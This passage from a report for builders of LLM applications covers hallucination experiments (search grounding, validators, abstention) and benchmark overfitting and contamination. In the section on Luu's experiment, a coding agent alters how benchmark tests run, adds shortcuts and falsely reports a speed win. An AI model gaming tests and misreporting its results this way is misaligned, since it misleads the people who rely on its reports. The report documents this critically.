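The EBU's examples sometimes suggest which part of a product failed. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The search had supplied an outdated page, although a better model might have accounted for its date. In another answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death. It evidently had the right information and failed to use it, so better search results would probably not have helped. For most errors, an outsider cannot tell which part failed. When an AI medical scribe records the wrong drug, the speech recognition may have got the name wrong, or the model that wrote the note may have changed it.

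ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds of BBC testing. Fewer of its answers had significant sourcing problems in the second round, but its accuracy did not improve. OpenAI may have improved how the product searched for and cited pages. But the BBC also switched from the paid business version to the free one, and OpenAI may have updated the model without changing its name, so the comparison cannot show why sourcing improved.

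This limits what a builder can learn from audits of other companies' products. Gemini's 76% mostly reflects how the free Gemini app handled sources in mid-2025. A developer who used the same model with a different search system and displayed the sources separately might avoid most of those faults and introduce new ones. Even when auditing their own app, builders can tell whether the model causes the errors only by changing one part at a time and repeating the same questions.

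## Experiments on search, answer checking and abstention

The cleanest way to test a remedy is to give the same model the same questions with and without it. Researchers have tested search and some methods of getting models to abstain this way. The best evidence on validators comes from comparing their results with human judgments.

### How search helps and where it fails

A model with a search tool turns the user's question into search queries. The search system returns pages or extracts, the application adds that text to the prompt, and the model writes an answer with links to its sources. An application that answers from private documents works the same way but searches those documents instead.

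Answering from search results can go wrong at three points. The search may find the wrong page, as when Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 for news of a vaccine trial. The model may misread a good page. Or it may cite a page that doesn't support the claim, which is hard to notice because the link works and the page is about the right subject.

Search helps a great deal on short questions with one answer. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered 49% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. The two runs differed in other ways too, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. SimpleQA's makers estimate that about 3% of its questions are faulty, so there is little room for improvement. These results are encouraging for quiz apps, because trivia questions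 look much like SimpleQA's.

The model that answers best from memory isn't always the best at working from documents. Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses separate sets of questions for memory, search and supplied documents. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory (76.4% to 63.2%) but lower on supplied documents (69.0% to 74.2%). A builder who plans to ground every answer in documents should therefore look at the document score first.

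### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to test models on questions that one search would not settle. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One is about how a branch of statistics handles incomplete observations, and another is a request for five code libraries that do a particular networking job. After the model replies, a second model acting as the user generates two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three turns. The prompts include an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

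In law, research and medicine, a judging system splits each reply into claims and selects up to five. It checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim, using the full text where necessary. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In programming, the system checks the whole reply, which counts as a hallucination if it contains any invented package, function or argument. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used only 100 questions in each of the first three fields, so their comparisons use 500 conversations per model.

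They ran two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning, both with and without web search. The figures are hallucination rates in percent:

| Field | Opus, no search | Opus, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
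| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by a little under a third. The project's website, HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, lists both models at about 30% with search, which is right for Opus but too low for GPT-5.2.

These rates count a true claim as a failure if the cited source supports only part of it or, in law, if the citation gives the wrong year. A system with a 30% failure rate could therefore make false claims much less often than that, though a reader who relies on its citations is still being misled.

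On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims with content the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. So with search, GPT-5.2 nearly always named a real source, but the source did not support about half of its claims.

Fan and colleagues suspect that file formats are the cause. Many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from a search link, and GPT-5.2 cited papers more often than Claude, which tended to cite encyclopedic pages. If Fan and colleagues are right, a builder can avoid much of the problem by choosing sources that the tool can read in full.

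### Whether search can make a model worse

Hallucination rates were higher with search in two of the table's eight comparisons. GPT-5.2's rate in law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus's in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Someone could accurately cite these two results to say that search made leading models hallucinate more, but on average it cut the rate by about half for Opus and by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2.

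The evidence that search does harm is weak, though. The law figures come from at most 1,500 claims for each version of the model, and the programming figures from 600 replies. Differences of two or three points could easily be chance in samples of that size, especially since claims from the same conversation tend to share mistakes. Changing how long GPT-5.2 reasoned had a bigger effect than adding search. Its rate in law without search was 28.8% on the low setting, 33.5% on medium and 25.7% on high. Much of Opus's increase in programming came from one less common language, Elixir, where the rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0% over 150 replies.

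It seems that search did not clearly help in those two cases but helped a lot in most of the others. Both models date from late 2025, so the gain may be larger or smaller now.

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. On the research questions, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies, apparently because the earlier mistakes were still in the model's context. In programming the rate fell, since users' requests tend to narrow from building a program to fixing one function. Follow-up turns matter more for a chat assistant than for a quiz app, which can avoid them by generating each question in a fresh call.

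### What a validator catches and what it throws away

A validator's detection rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of right answers it rejects. The filter that Harris and colleagues first used on their public health questions had a detection rate of about 70% and a false-alarm rate of nearly 40%.

As the generating model improves, a larger share of the validator's rejections are false alarms. Suppose a validator catches 90% of wrong questions and rejects 5% of right ones. If 200 of 1,000 questions are wrong, it rejects 180 wrong ones and 40 right ones. If only 20 are wrong, it rejects 18 wrong ones and 49 right ones, so most of the questions it rejects are right.

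New facts are especially likely to cause false alarms. Churchill (2026), in *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination*, describes a small firm's system for picking out AI news. The system found an Anthropic announcement about a standard for controlling laboratory equipment, but the next step marked it as probably invented because the details sounded too odd. Opening the page confirmed that the announcement was real. This is only one anecdote, but any validator working from memory has the same difficulty with events after its training, and this would happen constantly in a quiz on last week's news.

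Fan and colleagues compared HalluHard's judge, which always looks for evidence, with two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims about research papers. On whether the source supported the claim, the judge matched the students' joint verdict 87.9% of the time. SAFE, an older checker that reads only the short extracts in search results, matched it 81.8% of the time. The difference is about seven claims, so it is only modest evidence that a validator should read whole pages.

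Agreement rates can also make a judge look better than it is, since one that rejected every claim would still score well if most of the claims were unsupported. A builder testing a validator should count the unsupported claims it accepts separately from the supported claims it rejects.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using a leaderboard where 71 models had answered about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of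 the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Choosing another company's model therefore helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors* probably overstates the problem a little, because it compares the models' agreement with random choice. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would agree more often than random choice predicts. Errors in the answer key would also add to the agreement, since two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

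The effect on a quiz can still be large. Suppose a generator marks the wrong option, and a validator from another company, which answers without seeing the marked option, is also wrong on half of such questions. If the validator's mistakes were random, about 17% of the faulty questions would get through. If the two models chose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, 30% would get through. The check would still catch 70% of the faulty questions, although the validator answers only half of them correctly, because the models also disagree when they choose different wrong options.

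Results in forecasting are similar. On 568 questions about future events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because the same unexpected events lead all forecasters to make errors, but this also applies to people.

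Models seem to agree less when they have to write an answer instead of picking one. Two models in Churilov's study of software packages shared only about 22% of the names that either had invented. This suggests having a validator write its own answer before it sees the options, though none of these studies tested that on quiz questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This judge overrated weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. So if a builder upgrades the model that writes the questions but keeps the old validator, the validator may start rejecting good questions because it gets the answers wrong.

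### Asking the same model twice

A builder can also check an answer by asking the model the same question several times and keeping the answer only if the replies match. A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. Comparing the replies usually takes another model call, because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy".

Kalai and colleagues' experiment on SimpleQA, in which the system abstained if two answers disagreed, allows a rough count of what this gains and loses. Their penalised score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro had 71% right and a score of 0.43, so 28% of its answers were wrong. With the check it had 61% right and a score of 0.52, which leaves 9% wrong. The same subtraction gives these figures for every 100 questions:

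| Model | Wrong without check | Wrong with check | Right answers lost | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 | 9 | 10 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 14 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 47 | 15 | 13 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 20 | 3 | 0.3 |

The check removed about two thirds of the first three models' errors but only a third of Opus's. Opus was already abstaining on about a third of the questions, so it may have declined many of those it would have wavered on.

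For every model, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones, which makes it worthwhile for almost any product. But two replies can agree and still be wrong, because the check cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. Of the answers that passed, about 13% of Gemini's and 37% of Opus's were still wrong. SimpleQA is hard, so these error rates would be lower on an ordinary quiz.

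### Setting a threshold for abstention

Agreement is one measure of a model's confidence. An application can also prompt the model for a confidence percentage and withhold any answer whose percentage is below a threshold set by the builder.

If the confidence figures are accurate, an application that withholds answers with confidence *c* loses c/(1−c) right answers for each error it avoids. This ratio rises with the threshold, from about 0.4 at 30% confidence to 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%.

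GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA are at the low end of the range for right answers lost per error avoided. By abstaining when unsure instead of always guessing, it gave about 6 fewer right answers and about 57 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, assuming that nearly all its other guesses were wrong. That is roughly one right answer lost for every ten errors avoided. The loss was this small because most of the questions were too hard for the model.

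The confidence figures are often inaccurate. All four models in the larger experiment kept answering even when the stated penalties meant that answering lowered their expected score, so a builder cannot assume that answers marked "90% sure" are right 90% of the time. It is safer to check a few hundred answers by hand and see how often the ones with that figure are right.

Telling a model not to guess can have a large effect. *Calling the AI bluff*, a September 2026 test by the AI services marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, had 16 models extract facts such as prices and authors from web pages. Each item was a pair of pages that differed in one row, so that the fact appeared on one page but not the other. Both pages contained a decoy, such as a "last updated" date when the model was asked for the publication date.

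When prompted to return an empty value for anything not on the page, and not to guess, the models filled in a missing fact 20.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% without that instruction. Gemini 3.8 Flash's errors fell from 14 in 36 to 1, while Solar Pro 4's fell from 35 to 19.

The test was small, with one run per model, and the models were given the page, so they could check it for the fact. That is easier than judging whether they can recall a fact correctly. The error rate covers only pages where the fact was missing, so a model that always returned an empty value would get a perfect score. The figures therefore do not show how many right answers were lost because of the instruction. Even so, a builder can try the instruction in a minute. In a quiz app, the schema would have to accept an empty answer or fewer questions than the player requested.

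Models still have trouble abstaining when asked about obscure facts. Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions, some about little-known artworks and research papers and others about things that do not exist. The models declined to answer more readily when the subject was invented. A model may have seen just enough about a real but obscure painting to make a guess seem reasonable. HalluHard's website calls this a "dangerous middle zone", and a player's request for difficult trivia is likely to lead the model to such subjects.

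Reasoning before answering sometimes helped. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often when it reasoned first, particularly on obscure subjects, but the DeepSeek models abstained less often.

### Cost, delay and the choice for a product

Machine checking is now cheap. The searches for HalluHard's judge cost about 11 cents for roughly 120 claims, excluding the cost of model calls. In the test of web pages, reading 84 pages cost between 0.3 and 17 cents, depending on the model. The two students needed around ten hours for their 120 claims, or about five minutes per claim.

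At the same rates, an automated check of 10,000 quiz questions would cost about $9 in search fees, and a human check would take more than 800 hours. Trivia takes less time to check than a research paper, but the gap would still be very large. People are more useful checking the questions that a validator rejects and a random sample of those it accepts. The builder needs that sample to learn what the validator misses. Reviewers also disagree with each other. When judging whether a source supported a claim, the students gave different verdicts 7.5% of the time.

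Delay depends on which steps must run in sequence. A model can generate two samples of the same answer in parallel, which doubles the cost of generation but adds little time before the comparison. Search, however, has to finish before the model can write, and a validator cannot start until the answer exists. If search, writing and validation each took three seconds, the whole process would take nine.

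The builder of a quiz written in advance can ground every question in a page, have a model from another company answer it independently, and discard anything doubtful. Discarded questions are easy to replace, so the threshold for keeping a question can be strict, and even a validator with a high false-alarm rate is worth using.

A live assistant has to deal with the question the user asked and cannot swap it for an easier one. The first priority should be grounding its answers in sources, and it should be allowed to say that the sources don't contain the answer. A strict threshold would annoy users, and making everyone wait for a validator is harder to justify unless mistakes are serious, as they are with medicines or refunds.

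An app that lets players type any topic falls between the two. It can prepare quizzes on popular topics ahead of time and use the slower, riskier live process for the rest. Someone who asks for a quiz on a village football club might accept a ten-second wait, or three questions instead of five.

The remaining option is to run no model during play and instead use a bank of questions that people have already checked, whether people or a model wrote them. Every player then sees the same questions, and when someone reports a mistake, the builder can correct it once for everybody.

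Quizaic started with a public question bank but dropped it because it covered too little. A model can now help fill those gaps before people check the results. For a pub quiz, a school course or a game with set categories, a vetted bank is probably the most reliable choice. It will still contain some errors, as SimpleQA does. Some answers will also go out of date, so each question should include its source and the date somebody last checked it.

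## Experiments on benchmark overfitting

Many builders choose a model by its published benchmark scores. This works only if a model that does well on the benchmark's questions also does well on new ones. Benchmark overfitting is a gain in score that does not carry over to new tasks of the same kind.

### How a score can overstate ability

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability if the model saw the answers in training, or if the developer trained it on similar tasks, chose among versions of it by their scores, or published only the best of many results.

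Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data, can be accidental. People post test questions online and build new datasets from them, and developers collect these along with other text from the web. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that a filter that removes exact copies can miss paraphrases. The most direct evidence of contamination is a model reciting a test question. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of an arithmetic problem that contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age". If a model given only "Jerica is" completes the phrase exactly, the problem was very probably in its training data.

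Training on similar tasks can raise a score without any leaked answers. To improve results on a test of four-option science questions, a developer can train the model on thousands of others like them, which teaches it the format and the question writers' habits. *Line Goes Up* (2025) cites a study in which training on the practice portion of question-answering datasets doubled performance. A search of the training data for the test questions would find nothing, and the model might score just as well on new questions in the same style, so a tester has to change the task itself to reveal the problem.

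Developers often finish training with several candidate versions and release the one that scores best on a benchmark. Part of that version's lead is luck, which a retest on new questions would remove. Another part may come from a strength that matters only on that benchmark, in which case the model would do poorly on other kinds of test.

A developer can also submit many versions, or the same version many times, and publish only the highest score. Without a complete record of the submissions, a reader cannot tell whether that score was the only result or the best of thirty.

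In a small experiment, *CoEval* (2026) trained a small model to memorise the answers to 200 public science questions, then tested it on 100 new ones. Its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 100% on the public questions and from 53% to 74% on the new ones. So about 21 points of the 37.5-point rise carried over to new questions, and about 16 came from memorisation alone. Some of the 21 points may reflect familiarity with the format rather than better knowledge of science.

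### New arithmetic problems

GSM8k is a public set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the top models scored above 95% on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this performance reflected real ability. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style and kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

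A lower score on new problems is evidence of overfitting only if the new problems are no harder, so Zhang and colleagues had people try both old and new problems. Given four old problems and one new one, people identified the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones.

The worst models did about 8% worse on the new set. Models more likely to generate the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorised it. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even overfitted models could do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, did 6% worse but still solved more than half of the new problems.

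The leading developers may have filtered their data better, or their models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for one model alone. If they are right, contamination adds little to a score when the model can already do the task. It could still inflate scores on obscure trivia, because reasoning can rarely supply a missing fact.

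### Models that recite test sets

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for more direct evidence in four base models, which had only been pretrained. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. One reproduced a programming problem, including the misspelling "examble".

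The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options and the reference answer. They also recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval (code) leaked | OpenBookQA (science) leaked | TriviaQA leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
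| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.3% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | under 0.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | under 0.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The adjustment drops ERNIE from first place to last. But it is too harsh to estimate ability, because it treats every leaked question as one the model could not have solved by itself. It lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.7, though a model of that size could surely solve many of those short problems unaided. ERNIE's true average probably lies between its original and adjusted averages, so its true rank is unknown.

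TriviaQA hardly leaked, although it has been public since 2017. That is mildly reassuring, but a model may have memorized an answer even if it can't reproduce the question word for word. Contamination is also harder to define for trivia than for arithmetic. A model that learned who won a prize from an encyclopedia has the knowledge the test is meant to measure. The score is misleading only if the model answers the test's questions more accurately than other questions about similarly obscure facts.

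Commercial models may also have memorized benchmark questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could supply missing parts of multiple-choice questions, such as a wrong option. A model can't deduce the exact wording of a wrong option, so a match suggests that it memorized the question. All three models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.

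### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public code repositories. A model must fix a fault in the code, and the fix must pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024, and developers regularly reported their scores. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and urged others to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

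Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The flawed problems, about 82 in all, make up about 16% of the full benchmark of 500. If none of them could be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

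OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a setting that its description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, over as many as 15 turns. All three models reproduced fixes or details of the problem text. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

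This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems. It does not show how many points they gained as a result, and OpenAI gives no estimate. Exposure would be hard to avoid, because developers routinely train models on the public repositories that the problems come from.

Other work found that the tests could be too lenient as well as too strict. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to catch wrong fixes that had been passing. The top five agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, and all of the top 30 changed rank. A language model wrote the extra tests, so some of them may reject good fixes. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also reports that an agent with open access can find the published fix during the test, which inflates its score even if the fix was not in the model's training data.

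OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis has since replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) describes this newer benchmark as having 113 original tasks with no published solutions.

Developers can still train for a particular style of task even when a benchmark's tasks are original. MaxxBench, released in October 2026, takes 89 of the DeepSWE tasks and changes the requirements or the starting code. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder, which could be checked by testing people on both versions, as was done for GSM1k.

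The researchers also found signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had seen hidden tests for a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions don't specify vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the four ranges that the hidden tests check. Vocal ranges are fairly standard, so this example is not conclusive by itself. Better evidence is that Kimi K3.1 Pro listed apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, while the older Kimi K3 did so on only six.

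### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. It has no fixed answer key to leak, since users keep writing new prompts.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

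Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary chance. That is true, but a developer with many entries can exploit chance. If the margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of a score is about 11 points. The best of ten identical copies would then score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

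Singh and colleagues suggest larger effects, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a simulated gain of about 100 points with ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points with twenty in another. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

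Arena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck. If the versions really differ, the winner is better at pleasing the site's voters. Arena said that any developer could test privately, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough votes had come in after release. Willison was disappointed that Arena had not addressed the cherry-picking. He argued that if companies can try dozens of models and quietly withdraw the low scores, the public loses useful information about how well they are doing.

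Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena's data improves performance on other tests. They trained three copies of a model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples coming from Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, which has 500 Arena prompts similar to those in training and uses a language model as judge. The copies beat the same opposing model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Their scores did not improve on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where they got 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

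Arena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the result does not measure a gain on the live site. The experiment also does not show that the training is useless for products, because users of a chat assistant may write prompts much like Arena's. A quiz app depends more on knowledge, which the training did not improve. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on it.

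Llama 4 is also a case of selective reporting across benchmarks. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Someone who downloaded one of these models could not expect it to match all the published scores.

### Public and private questions in AA-Omniscience

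AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge that subtracts a point for every wrong answer, gave a contrary result. Some of its questions are public and the rest are private, so a model that had memorised the public answers should do better on the public part. When version 1.1 came out in October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on the two parts. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower.

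The comparison needs both the correlation and the average difference. If memorisation had added ten points to every model's public score, the correlation could still be almost perfect, but the average difference would be ten points. The average difference could be zero if some models had gained a lot and others had lost as much, but the correlation would then be lower. Isolated cases could still go unnoticed, because one model with 15 extra points would move the average of 86 models by less than 0.2 points.

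This is good evidence that memorised public answers did not generally inflate the scores. It may be weaker evidence that developers keep such questions out of their training data. Artificial Analysis had removed the previously public questions from version 1.1, so the current public ones may have been too new for any model to have trained on. If so, the result mainly shows that the two parts were equally hard at launch, and a gap that opened later would be a warning sign that models had trained on the public questions.

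Comparing public and private scores also cannot detect training for a narrow kind of task. A developer could train a model on thousands of its own questions about the test's topics, or train it to abstain exactly when the penalty means that guessing would lower its expected score. Either would raise both scores by about the same amount without improving the model on other topics.

Private test questions also have to stay out of training data. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the developers' servers. They believed that developers do not typically train on such material, but held back some extra problems in case any did.

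### A program that overfitted its benchmark

A program that a model writes can also overfit. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes a 2026 experiment with a regular-expression engine, a program that searches text for patterns such as dates or email addresses. Luu left a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to work on the engine for a month. The agent's target was rebar, a public set of speed tests, and Luu told it not to overfit.

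The agent reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival written in Rust. Luu then ran the engine on tests that the agent had not worked on. It was about ten times slower than the rival on the tests that finished in a reasonable time, and others took so long that Luu gave up waiting.

The win on rebar turned out to be false because the agent had changed how the tests ran. Under the proper rules, its engine was 1.5 times slower than the rival. Luu later found other shortcuts, including a search that returned the number of matches without looking at the text. The gap between "1.4 times faster" and "ten times slower" therefore exaggerates the overfitting, since part of the gap came from a bad measurement.

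Luu also told the agent that the engine would be judged on a hidden set of tests. After more work, the engine was 2.4 times slower than the rival on that set, and four times slower on the tests Luu thought mattered most. This was one project with no comparison run, so the extra working time may explain some of the improvement.

The program was overfitted in this experiment, not the model, so the result is not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol's own benchmark scores are inflated. It does show a risk for builders who let an agent tune an application against a test. An agent that rewrites a quiz prompt until the validator approves more questions might succeed by making the questions trivial, or by finding phrasings that the validator tends to accept. A set of hand-checked questions that the agent never sees would help expose this.

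### Whether laboratories cheat

Recitation shows that a model was trained on test material, but not that anyone included it on purpose. ERNIE is the most suspicious case, because it wrote out questions in the order of the test file, with the answers. That suggests that the file itself was in the training data, but it could have ended up there through a careless download.

Some developers publish the precautions they take. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact copies, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Test makers can also put a unique string of characters, known as a canary, in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for such strings and password-protecting published test sets. These measures reduce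 contamination, but they do not stop a developer from training on similar tasks or choosing model versions by their test scores.

In 2025, a Google DeepMind employee replied to a startup founder's essay that questioned recent benchmark gains. The employee did not work on pretraining but had looked into an earlier allegation of contamination by reading internal documents and talking to the lead engineer. The employee wrote that the company had several defences against leaks, but that some test questions could get through because papers and blog posts quote them without marking them. The employee also said that Google works to raise its scores on prominent benchmarks and that some overfitting was likely, especially on Chatbot Arena and at other companies too. The denial of deliberate contamination deserves some caution because an employee has an interest in making it. The admission about overfitting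 is more credible because it reflects badly on the company.

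## What builders report about benchmarks and their own apps

That reply was to an essay by Dean Valentine, a founder of ZeroPath, which uses language models to find security flaws in software. *On Recent AI Model Progress* (Valentine, 2025) makes a detailed case for trusting a builder's experience over published scores. Valentine also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong under the name lc, as *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*, and other builders and laboratory employees replied there.

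### A scanner that stopped getting better

Valentine and three friends began the project in June 2024. Within three months Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they replaced GPT-4o with it in parts of their scanner. Scores on their internal benchmark immediately began to approach the maximum. The scanner made fewer basic mistakes and was better at describing flaws and judging their severity.

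Over the following months the team tried nearly every major new model. Scores on public tests such as SWE-bench kept rising, but only two later versions of Claude helped the scanner, and only slightly. No other model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference to the internal benchmark or to the developers' ability to find new bugs. The scanner improved a lot in that time, but Valentine attributed this to ordinary engineering.

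At first he worried that his team had designed it badly. Then he talked to other founders backed by the startup investor Y Combinator, and most described the same pattern of an impressive announcement, good benchmark scores and mediocre results in their own product. Because they worked in different industries, his team's design was less likely to be the cause. He concluded that the reported gains did not reflect economic usefulness or general ability.

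This is better evidence than a vague impression because the team tried each model on the same job, and the labs could hardly have trained on the team's private tests. The jump with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also showed that the tests could detect a real improvement.

### Cheating, narrow tests or a wish to impress

Valentine considered whether the labs were cheating. High scores attract investment and staff, nobody has faced legal consequences for training on a test, and nearly all the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic cited at launch had public questions. He guessed that cheating explained only part of the gap, and the evidence on contamination and overfitting supports roughly the same conclusion.

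He wrote more about the possibility that the tests do not measure usefulness. An IQ test helps predict how a person will do at work, partly because people do not train for it and evolution did not shape the brain to pass it, but developers shape models with benchmarks in mind. Most benchmarks also resemble school exams, with short, self-contained puzzles, whereas his scanner has to navigate a large codebase, work out what the program is supposed to protect and spot where the protection fails. He offered to bet that the first model to master Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, would still be unemployable as a software engineer.

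His last explanation was that models are trained to look good. Security engineers have more warnings than they can handle, so ZeroPath told models to report only flaws that affected a live service, preferably one that attackers could reach from the internet. The models followed this instruction only some of the time and kept reporting "potential" problems that nobody could exploit. Such reports can sound clever, and a user chatting with a model can ignore them, but in a product that passes one model's output to the next step, they cause failures in later steps.

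Another founder in the LessWrong discussion described a similar problem with a model meant to recommend products to customers. The company found it almost impossible to make the model respond that it lacked information. It would reinterpret its instructions so that it could give a substantial answer. The founder was thinking of abandoning the project. Someone replied that telling a model to "give up" under stated conditions had worked for their team, which fits the evidence that permission to abstain can cut hallucination sharply.

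### What other builders and the laboratories replied

A commenter named Byrnes argued that cheating was not the main cause. He pointed to Kagi, a paid search engine that tests models on questions it keeps offline. Its ranking looked much like the public ones, and newer models also did better on its test. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.6%, so at least part of the progress on self-contained questions was real.

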